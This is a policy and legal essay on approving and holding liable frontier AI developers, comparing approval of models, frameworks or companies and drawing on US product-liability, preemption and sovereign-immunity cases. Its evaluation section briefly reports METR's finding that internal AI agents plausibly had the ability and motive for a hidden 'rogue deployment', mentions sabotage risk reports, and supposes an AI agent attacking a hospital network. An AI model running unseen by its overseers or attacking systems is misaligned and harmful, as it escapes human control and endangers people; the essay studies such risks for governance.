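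Anthropic's own documents also go out of date quickly. The company publishes its risk report every three to six months. The August edition ran to 186 pages and disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). But it covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication.

What the regulator approves therefore matters as much as how fast it works.

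| What the regulator approves | What officials would judge | When the approval goes out of date | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Test results and safeguards for a particular release | At the next significant update | Risks from models the company uses only internally |
| A safety framework | The company's thresholds, planned tests and promises | When the framework no longer fits the latest models | Whether the company kept its promises for a given model |
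| The company | How it tests, handles warnings and decides to stop | When its staff, managers or methods change | A single dangerous release by a well-run company |

Approving each model gives the most protection against a release that nobody can undo, but it relies most on the tests that have become hard to interpret. Approving the company, as Norway largely does offshore, relies on records, interviews and inspections, which officials in other industries know how to use, and the approval doesn't lapse every few months. Feakins and colleagues' criticism also lends some support to approving the company, because much of the evidence they want concerns its decisions. They object to AI researchers who treat safety culture as relevant only for less capable systems, and suggest it may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

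One compromise is to approve a range of models in advance. In its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). A regulator could accept a similar argument and require a new submission only when a model fell outside the scope, which would spare it the weekly updates. But someone would have to measure each new model to know whether it was still within the scope, and the company would have an incentive to find that it was.

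It would probably be most workable for the regulator to approve the company and require separate approval of individual models only for the few decisions that need it, such as releasing the weights of a model that has reached a dangerous capability. This would also reduce the risk of a backlog like the one at England's Building Safety Regulator.

### Judging evidence without producing it

Supporters of a gatekeeper can reply that governments already have some experience evaluating frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute has done so since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the first half of 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026)). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability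 and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without any human's knowledge. An official able to reach such a conclusion could also challenge a safety plan.

Companies still choose whether to submit their models to the institute, however. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it, the first time it had done so. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra. Under an acceptance regime, a company that withheld its model from the institute would not get permission to release it.

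Expert testers can also have problems that interrupt their work. After the Mythos 5 incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). If those evaluations had been a condition of release, the government would have had to delay every affected model for weeks or allow its release without those tests.

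A regulator doesn't have to run every test itself. HSE inspectors expect a platform's operator to demonstrate its case on paper. An earlier METR review shows that this can work for AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had inferred too much from a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said that the report's evidence did not establish it. A regulator in that position could have refused to accept the report until the company improved it.

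Officials can also demand information that only the company can provide. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). But a company can only report what it knows. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. During that time, it couldn't have reported the gap to a regulator, and a reviewer who relied on its paperwork would have missed it too.

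In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a plan for this division of labour, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes how California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. They also warn that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work. An approval regime written around today's tests would run that risk, because companies would keep passing those tests after the tests had stopped being very informative.

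The number of staff needed may not be the obstacle. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a regulator did the same for four kinds of risk, twice a year, at each of the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, it would need fewer than 60 full-time specialists, plus managers, lawyers and support staff. The estimate is crude, since some companies would need much less attention and some questions much more.

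Finding those specialists would be harder. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Governments would be hiring from the same small group as the companies they regulate, and anyone who can find the flaw in a frontier developer's safety case could probably get a job there writing safety cases. This strengthens Hopkins's argument for paying regulators much more than usual.

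## What official approval has meant for liability

If a regulator accepts a flawed safety plan and the flaw causes an accident, the company will cite the acceptance in court, and the victims will reply that it proves only that an official also made a mistake. American courts have heard versions of this dispute for decades, mostly about medicines, medical devices and aircraft. They have sometimes treated official approval as one piece of evidence among many and sometimes as enough to defeat the victim's claim.

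Two legal rules can protect a company with official approval. A compliance defence applies once the court has looked at what the company did. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, stops the claim before a court considers how careful the company was. Preemption matters because Americans hurt by a product normally sue under state law, while federal agencies approve many of those products.

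### Compliance as evidence

A company that breaks a safety regulation is usually negligent for that reason alone, if the regulation was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. But according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law journal article, courts treat regulations as minimum levels of care, so a company's compliance is only evidence that the jury can weigh.

Critics of the tort system wanted courts to give more weight to compliance with safety regulations. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, considered and rejected this when it wrote its summary of product liability law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Under section 4, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. A court should also consider compliance, but it can still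 find a compliant product defective.

After a man died in a 1988 plane crash, his widow sued Beech Aircraft over the design of the plane, which dated from 1968 and had no shoulder harnesses. New Mexico's supreme court held that she could prove her case without showing that the company had violated any regulation, code or standard that applied to the plane.

The rule treats the two sides unequally because officials write a regulation before the accident and for a whole class of products, and the company usually knows more about its own product than they did. If compliance were a full defence, the company would have no legal reason to act on anything it learned after the regulation was written.

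Some states depart from the ordinary rule. In Pennsylvania, Mundy (2023), a state supreme court justice, announced a judgment that kept evidence of compliance out of product liability trials. Such cases are decided on the condition of the product, not on how careful its maker was. In Texas, a jury must presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question, or had federal approval. The victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government. A 1995 Michigan law went further and barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs, with exceptions for companies that had misled or bribed officials. The legislature repealed it in 2023.

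Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, argues that a single principle explains most of the American decisions. When legislators or regulators have made a policy decision that bears on a claim, courts defer to it, even if no statute obliges them to. A court can still ask whether the company should have done more if officials only set a minimum, but not if they fully resolved the safety question.

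On this account, an approval should protect a company only on the points officials considered. British assessors of chemical plants examined selected parts of each safety report in detail, so they made no real decision about the parts they skimmed. A court following Geistfeld's principle would ask whether the official had considered the specific safeguard the victims say was missing.

### Three injured patients

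Whether federal law preempts state law can depend on the wording of one clause. In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA power over new devices. The Act also barred states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Congress did not specify whether a jury's verdict counted as a state requirement, and the Supreme Court had to decide that over the next three decades.

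In 1990, the pacemaker Lora Lohr depended on failed, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the cause was probably a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Stevens (1996) explained for the Supreme Court in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* that the manufacturer, Medtronic, had bypassed full FDA approval through a shortcut for devices "substantially equivalent" to ones already on sale in 1976. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full approval and 20 hours on each shortcut review.

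The court let Lohr's claims proceed. The shortened review was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form. In its letter to Medtronic at the time, the FDA had also warned that the decision did not amount to official approval and that suggesting otherwise would break the law.

The shortcut had become the normal route because the FDA could not keep up with full reviews. By 1983, about 1,000 of the 1,100 new devices in the highest risk class had reached the market as "substantially equivalent" to existing devices.

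*Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2008, ended differently. In 1996 a doctor inserted a Medtronic balloon catheter into one of Charles Riegel's coronary arteries and inflated it five times, to a pressure of 10 atmospheres. The label gave a limit of eight and warned against using the device in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued, alleging faults in the design, labelling and manufacture.

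The FDA had put this catheter through its full process, reviewing its design, manufacturing methods and label, and had found reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. Medtronic then had to make it with almost no deviation from the approved specifications, and needed permission for any change that affected safety. The court held by eight votes to one that these were federal requirements specific to this device. It also held that a state's ordinary duty of care was a "requirement", so the Riegels' claims would add to federal law.

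Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, also defended the result as policy. He argued that the FDA weighs the people a device will save against the people it will harm. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half the children who used it survived, because the alternatives were worse. A jury sees only the injured patient, because the patients who benefited are not in court.

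Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the Act to give patients more protection after the Dalkon Shield, knew about the lawsuits over that device, and gave no sign of wanting to end them. She thought Congress had written the clause to deal with states such as California, which ran their own approval systems. Justice Stevens found her history persuasive but voted with the majority because he thought the word "requirement" covered more than Congress had in mind. On his reading, legislators who wanted to prevent 50 separate state approval systems had also ended many lawsuits without meaning to.

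About a year later, the drug company Wyeth lost a similar argument in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, and some of it reached an artery. She developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm.

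The FDA had first approved injectable Phenergan in 1955 and had approved later versions of the label, which warned about gangrene. But the label did not specifically warn against this method of injection, even though giving the drug through a drip almost eliminated the risk. At least 20 patients had lost limbs in similar incidents since the 1960s. The trial judge told the jurors they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements but that compliance did not prove the warnings were adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to reflect her earlier settlement with the clinic.

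Wyeth argued that it could not have changed an approved label. The court disagreed by six votes to three, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before getting approval. It wrote that the manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times". Wyeth would have had a defence only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change, and the company and the agency had barely discussed the question.

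### Why the device maker won and the drug maker lost

A thorough approval does not always protect a company from liability. In Lohr and Riegel, the thorough approval protected the company and the cursory one did not. But the approval in Levine did not protect the company, even though the FDA also requires extensive evidence before it approves a new drug. The table adds two 2011 cases that Geistfeld lists.

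| Case | What officials had done | Could the company add a warning or change the design by itself? | Had Congress written a clause displacing state law? | Could the victim's claim go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996), pacemaker lead | Compared it with an older device | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| *Riegel* (2008), heart catheter | Approved this specific design and label | Not in ways that affected safety, without permission | Yes | No, unless the company had broken federal rules |
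| *Wyeth* (2009), brand-name drug | Approved the drug and its label | Yes, it could strengthen a warning | No | Yes |
| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), generic drugs | Approved copies of a brand-name drug | No, the label had to match the brand's | No | No |
| *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), vaccine | Licensed the vaccine | No, a new design needed a new licence | Yes, for design claims | No |

Congress put a clause overriding some state requirements in the law on medical devices, but in 70 years it never added one for prescription drugs. The Supreme Court took this as powerful evidence that Congress wanted lawsuits to continue alongside FDA review.

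The company's freedom to act also mattered. Wyeth could have warned doctors without waiting for the regulator's approval, so it was still responsible for not doing so. Makers of generic drugs had to copy the brand-name label, and two years later the court held that patients could not sue them for failing to change it. This is awkward for patients, whose right to sue depends on whether the pharmacist gives them the brand-name drug or the generic. But it follows from the reasonable idea that a company should not be liable for omitting a step the law forbade it to take.

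An approval system that requires a company to get approval before every change weakens the case for holding the company liable. Britain's offshore rules guard against this by including an emergency exception and keeping the operator under a continuing duty to control risk. These provisions serve the same purpose as the FDA rule that defeated Wyeth's defense.

The two opinions also describe the regulator differently. *Riegel* treats the FDA as an expert body that has already weighed the risks and benefits correctly. *Wyeth* describes an agency with 11,000 drugs to watch and too few staff, which learns about many hazards because injured people sue. Both descriptions can be accurate. The FDA's judgement deserves most weight on the trade-offs it examined before approval, and least on dangers that emerged later, when the manufacturer has better information. *Riegel* doesn't make this distinction.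 The manufacturer must report new injuries to the FDA, but as long as it has obeyed the federal rules, patients generally cannot sue over the approved design, whatever the company has learned since approval.

The FDA changed its position on whether its approval preempts state lawsuits. Its former chief counsel wrote in 1997 that approval and state lawsuits usually operate independently, each adding a layer of protection. By 2006 the agency had declared that approval of a drug label preempted conflicting state law, and it then supported Medtronic against the Riegels. The Supreme Court gave the 2006 statement no weight because the FDA had reversed itself without a reasoned explanation and without inviting comments. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer noted that the FDA might still preempt state law through specific regulations that made a label's warnings a maximum as well as a minimum.

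Even *Riegel* left companies with some liability. A state may award damages when a company has violated the federal requirements, because such claims "parallel" those requirements. A device maker can therefore be sued for departing from its approved design, but generally not for failing to improve that design.

### Suing the regulator

Even if approval shields the company from liability, the US government usually doesn't pay victims for a bad approval. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", roughly a decision that involves a policy judgement.

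On 11 July 1973 a Boeing 707 of the Brazilian airline Varig caught fire on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed it, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The fire allegedly started in a lavatory waste bin. US rules required bins that could contain a fire, and the victims' families said this one could not. American aviation officials had certified the plane's design in 1958, although there was no sign that any of them had looked at the bin. The families sued the US government over that certification.

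The families won on appeal and then lost in the Supreme Court. Burger (1984), the chief justice, wrote for a unanimous court in *United States v. Varig Airlines* that the FAA had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work because it had fewer than 400 engineers. One manufacturer estimated that a new wide-body aircraft involved about 300,000 drawings and 2,000 engineering reports. The court said that how the FAA used its engineers was a policy judgement that courts should not second-guess, and that the manufacturer and the operator had the duty to make the aircraft comply with the rules.

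The court decided a second case at the same time, about a small air-taxi plane that crashed near Las Vegas in 1968, killing four people. Its owner, John Dowdle, had bought it two years earlier, relying partly on the government's certificate for a newly installed cabin heater. The heater's fuel line started the fire that caused the crash. Nobody from the FAA appears to have inspected the heater. Dowdle could not recover from the government either, even though its certificate had influenced his decision to buy the plane.

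According to the officials' manual, engineers could not check everything, and their method assumed that the applicant had "completely checked all data". An approval system can leave a gap in checking if the company also relies on the officials, and each side can have a sensible reason for relying on the other. *Varig* keeps the legal duty with the company in that situation, so managers at least know that checking was their job.

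The government's protection has limits. In May 1979 two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe on his own. His family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data the law required, and had released a batch they knew was unsafe.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (Marshall 1988), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. Marshall rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything regulators do, and described a two-step test. A court asks whether the official had any choice, and then whether that choice involved the kind of policy judgement that the exception protects. An official has no choice about a rule that forbids issuing a licence without certain data. The ruling allowed the family to try to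 prove that officials had broken such a rule, but did not decide whether they had.

The federal government has remained protected from liability for certifying aircraft. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court again dismissed a suit over an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft.

The wording of an approval statute helps determine whether victims can sue the government. If the statute requires officials to refuse any plan that lacks specified test results, the government may face a claim when an official skips that check. If officials only have to be satisfied that the plan is adequate, the government will probably be immune. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to prefer vague duties, even though precise ones would make its approval more reliable.

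*Riegel* and *Varig* together can leave a patient with nobody to sue over an approved device's design. The FDA's judgement that the device was safe enough protects the maker, and the FDA can't be sued for making that judgement. When Congress barred most design claims against vaccine makers in 1986, it also created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. It set up nothing similar for devices.

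### Approved wells and licensed reactors

Outside medicine, approval has protected companies much less. In April 2010 the US offshore regulator approved BP's plan to temporarily close its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had asked to set a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed, far deeper than the rules normally allowed, and officials agreed the same day. Four days later the well blew out, and an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers.

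In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, ruled that BP had been grossly negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. The approvals evidently carried little weight, since BP did not avoid even the more serious finding of gross negligence. The regulator was assigned no share, but this is little evidence of how well the officials had done their job, because Barbier was dividing the fault among the companies.

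An important part of the ruling concerned the misreading of a test result, which officials could not have approved in advance. The plan they had approved called for a test of whether the well was sealed, and the crew ran it on the day of the blowout. The pressure readings were a sign that the well was not sealed, but BP's and Transocean's staff accepted an innocent explanation and carried on.

Gross negligence raised the maximum pollution penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled, and in 2015 BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion in such penalties. Federal oil pollution law also contained something close to a partial compliance defence. It capped an offshore operator's liability for economic losses at $75 million, in addition to clean-up costs, unless the spill resulted from gross negligence or a violation of federal safety rules. BP had already waived the cap. If it had kept the cap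 and had been merely careless while following the rules, fishermen and hoteliers would have had to bear most of their losses themselves or recover them from public funds.

Nuclear operators need official permission at more stages than almost any other business, and they still have to pay for accidents. British operators are liable without proof of fault, up to a limit. The leading American case concerns Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma that Kerr-McGee ran under a federal licence. In 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

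Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so Kerr-McGee argued that a state jury could not punish a licensed plant. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*. Congress had known that people could sue nuclear companies under state law and had left that right alone, so the court accepted the tension between federal regulation and state lawsuits.

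Later decisions gave licensed operators more protection. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, thousands of neighbours sued over radiation. A federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that the operators' duty was to stay within the federal dose limits, and other appeals courts have taken the same approach. A neighbour who received a dose below the limit therefore has no claim, even if the plant could have prevented the exposure cheaply. As in *Riegel*, liability depends on whether the company broke the federal standard.

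American nuclear law also requires reactor operators to fund compensation for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that amount, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operator's liability stops there, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses. The pool gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

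### What liability adds to approval

The economist Steven Shavell set out when liability and regulation each work best in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) raises the possibility of redesigning tort law to complement regulation instead of working against it.

Shavell compared liability and regulation on four points, two of which favour liability. Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks and what it would cost to reduce them, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Liability is also cheaper to run, since the courts act only when someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to check everybody. The other two points favour regulation because they weaken the threat of liability. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it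 causes, or it may escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm appears decades later or nobody can trace its source.

Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use both liability and regulation, since each fails in different circumstances. He also thought that complying with regulations should not automatically free a company from liability, because a regulator has to set one standard for many companies, and those that are more dangerous than average should do more than the standard requires.

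Suppose a regulator has accepted a company's safety plan, and the company then discovers a further safeguard that the plan does not require. The safeguard costs $20 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size, would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Society would therefore be better off by an expected $30 million if the company bought the safeguard.

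The company compares the $20 million with what the safeguard saves the company itself. That saving is the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by what the company could pay, multiplied by the chance that a court would make it pay.

| The company's position | What the safeguard saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully liable and able to pay $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Complete compliance defence | Nothing | No |
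| Defence that succeeds half the time | $25 million | Yes |
| Fully liable but able to pay only $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Defence that succeeds half the time, and able to pay only $5 billion | $12.5 million | No |

A complete defence removes the reason to go beyond the plan. An uncertain defence may leave that reason in place, and in this example the company still buys the safeguard as long as the defence fails more than 40% of the time. Liability can also fail when there is no defence. A company that can pay only $2 billion treats every larger disaster as if it cost $2 billion, so it rationally declines the safeguard. The last row combines an uncertain defence with a limited ability to pay. Either weakness alone would leave that company with a saving of $25 million and a reason to buy the safeguard, but with both it has no such reason.

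A regulator could order the $2 billion company to install the safeguard, if it knew the safeguard existed. Compulsory insurance, as in the nuclear industry, could also help. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 billion and understood the safeguard should lower the premium by about $50 million for a company that bought it. An insurer that couldn't tell a careful company from a careless one would charge both the same, and the company would again have no incentive to buy the safeguard.

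A compliance defence can also improve safety if the company loses it by departing from the plan. Suppose the same $2 billion company considers skipping a step that the plan requires. The step costs $30 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Without the defence, taking the step reduces the company's expected losses by 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so the company skips it unless the regulator catches it. If companies that follow their plans cannot be sued, taking the step removes a 2% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $40 million, so the company takes it. The defence therefore strengthens the incentive to follow the approved plan but removes the incentive to do more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger the plan covers.

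The example assumes that the company already knows about the extra safeguard, but much of the worry about dilution is that engineers stop looking for safeguards. Suppose a search would have a 50% chance of finding this one. Under full liability, finding it is worth $30 million to the company (the $50 million it saves minus the $20 million price), so the company should spend up to $15 million on the search. With a defence that succeeds half the time, finding it is worth only $5 million ($25 million minus $20 million), so the company should spend no more than $2.5 million. The company would still buy the safeguard if it knew about it, but the most it should spend on looking falls by five sixths.

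## What approval would mean for AI developers' liability

Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts down equipment, patients die, and their families sue the model's developer. Before the developer's safety plan matters, the court has to decide whether the developer should have foreseen such an attack, whether a reasonable safeguard would have stopped it, and how much of the blame belongs to whoever was running the agent. Courts have little experience with these questions. After several cyberattacks by AI agents exposed gaps in state AI laws, regulators had to rely on consumer protection statutes and lawsuits, according to Newsroom America's (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

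The table shows the likely position in the United States if the AI statute contains nothing about lawsuits.

| Model | Can the families sue the developer? | What does the plan prove? | Can the developer point to the regulator? | Can the families sue the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing-only | Yes, under ordinary law | Which dangers the developer knew about and what it promised to do | Hardly, since no official judged the plan | Almost never |
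| Acceptance | Usually, but federal acceptance could displace some state claims | The same, and that an official found the argument adequate | Yes, on the points the official examined | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |
| Licence | Usually, unless the claim conflicts with a federal licence condition | How the company promised to run itself | Yes, for conditions it met | Only if officials broke a mandatory rule |

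### What a filed plan proves

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave private citizens no right to sue over violations, and left duties under other laws in place. Families suing a developer would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

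The same is true of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. The federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. These penalties would punish the developer but not compensate anyone it has hurt. The bill neither creates new claims for victims nor protects developers from existing ones.

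A published framework would still help the families. If it lists autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers the company tests for, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen one. Competitors' frameworks would help too, because a safeguard that a rival has promised is probably feasible.

The framework also records the care the developer promised. American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own internal policy, but they generally don't treat the policy as the legal standard. If they did, a company with demanding rules would be easier to sue than one with none.

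SB 53 could give a framework more weight, because it turns a large developer's promises into a statutory duty. The families could argue that departing from the framework is negligent in itself, like breaking a safety regulation. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general and that a document written by a company is not a safety regulation. Courts will have to settle this. If they accept the families' argument, developers will have another reason to promise less, and a promise to act "as appropriate" would give the families almost nothing to use in court.

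A customer might also claim the framework was misleading. The families would find that harder to claim, because such claims often require the victim to have relied on the statement, and patients don't read the safety framework of a company whose software attacks their hospital.

The developer can also use the framework by showing that it did everything it promised. This is weak evidence of reasonable care if nobody else judged whether the promises were adequate. An audit may not add much. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would report whether a company substantially complied with its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

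Only the largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Many American courts apply a similar test when deciding whether a product's design was defective. A favourable report from a verifier would therefore be much more useful to a developer at trial than a clean audit.

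The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Breaking the AI Act might trigger this presumption, but breaking the Code of Practice for AI models would not do so automatically, because the Code is voluntary.

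### Who could sue the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers much more than developers. A verifier that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from lawsuits over any catastrophe the model later caused, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and the law would treat a verifier that had followed the bill's rules and the regulator's guidance as not having committed it. If the agent had destroyed $1 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the verifier.

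There is a reasonable argument for giving testing firms immunity. Their fees are tiny compared with the damage a frontier model might do, and few would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The immunity also leaves the developer as the main defendant, much as British offshore rules hold the operator responsible for its verifier's failures.

But it removes one of the verifier's main reasons to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. The Commerce Department would have to write rules for revoking a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would encourage verifiers to write down every problem they find, which is useful but might also produce long lists of minor recommendations.

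English law has been less protective of private certifiers. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

### When federal law might block the families

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill exempts "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, and ordinary negligence law fits that description.

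However, the bill does not mention lawsuits or common law. It displaces any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the three areas, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read "requirement" in the medical device law to include a state's ordinary duty of care. A developer might argue that a verdict against it for failing to publish test results imposes a new duty to disclose. The exception for general laws would probably defeat this argument. A claim about a missing safeguard would be even less likely to be displaced, because safeguards are outside the three areas. Adding a sentence to the bill that preserves common-law claims would remove the doubt.

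The bill also has no severability clause, which would set out what happens to the rest of the Act if a court strikes down one part. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a court could strike down the federal disclosure duties and leave the ban on state ones in force. Developers would then have no federal or state statutory duty to disclose, and the families' ordinary claims would matter even more.

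The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Trahan's later revision would not displace stronger state laws.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same sponsors, would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Negligence law doesn't specifically regulate AI, so the families' claims would probably have survived that draft too.

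The stalled Senate draft on a duty of care could have left victims worse off. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design nuclear or biological weapons. If that had included negligence law, victims of the worst disasters would have lost their state claims. They would have needed a federal right to sue for breach of the new duty, which the duty would not automatically have created. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, for example, lets the regulator prosecute breaches of its general duties but bars people from suing over them, so injured people sue for negligence instead.

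### What acceptance changes

If a regulator had accepted the developer's safety case, the developer would tell the jury that a government expert had examined its reasoning and found it adequate. By default, the jury could weigh this with the other evidence. In a lawsuit over a cyberattack, the acceptance should carry little weight if officials had studied only the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

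A federal regulator's approval of a safety plan could also defeat a claim entirely, even if Congress wrote nothing about lawsuits. Patients who sued over generic drug labels lost this way because the manufacturers could not lawfully change the labels. A developer that needed permission to change a safeguard could similarly argue that the law prevented it from adding the one the plaintiffs wanted.

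The families might answer that the developer could have withdrawn the model. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), another generic drug case, holding that a company does not have to leave the market to satisfy both federal and state law. A statute could avoid the problem by letting developers tighten safeguards, restrict access or withdraw a model at any time without the regulator's approval. That would also be better for safety, since developers could block an attack without delay.

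Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act raises these issues most directly, because a model would need approval before its release. If Congress enacted it without a clear provision on lawsuits, judges would have to infer what Congress wanted. They would also have to decide how much of the approval was the government's own judgement, since private organisations would do the testing. It took more than 30 years for the Supreme Court to settle what a much more explicit clause on medical devices meant.

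A legislature that wants the developer to remain fully responsible would need a statute that treats acceptance of a safety plan as evidence but not as a defence, and that expressly preserves claims under state common law. The statute would also need to require the developer to act on what it learns after acceptance, and require the official to record in the decision which dangers they examined, so that a court knows what the acceptance covered.

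A British acceptance regime would raise fewer problems of this kind, because Parliament has authority over both safety law and the law of negligence in England. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a producer a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the product's defect. A developer should not qualify for this defence if the regulator merely accepted safeguards the developer had chosen, but it might if the regulator had ordered it to use a particular safeguard and that safeguard caused the harm.

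### What a licence changes

A licence to develop frontier models would mostly concern the company's competence, so it would be weak evidence that a particular model was safe. A developer that had broken a licence condition would probably lose in court, but one that had met a precise federal condition might argue, as American nuclear operators have, that a jury cannot hold it to a stricter standard.

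The main advantage of licensing for victims is that the government can refuse to license a company that lacks insurance or the money to pay claims, as Britain does for nuclear sites. A filing law could also require insurance, but a company without it could keep operating while the government detected and penalised the breach.

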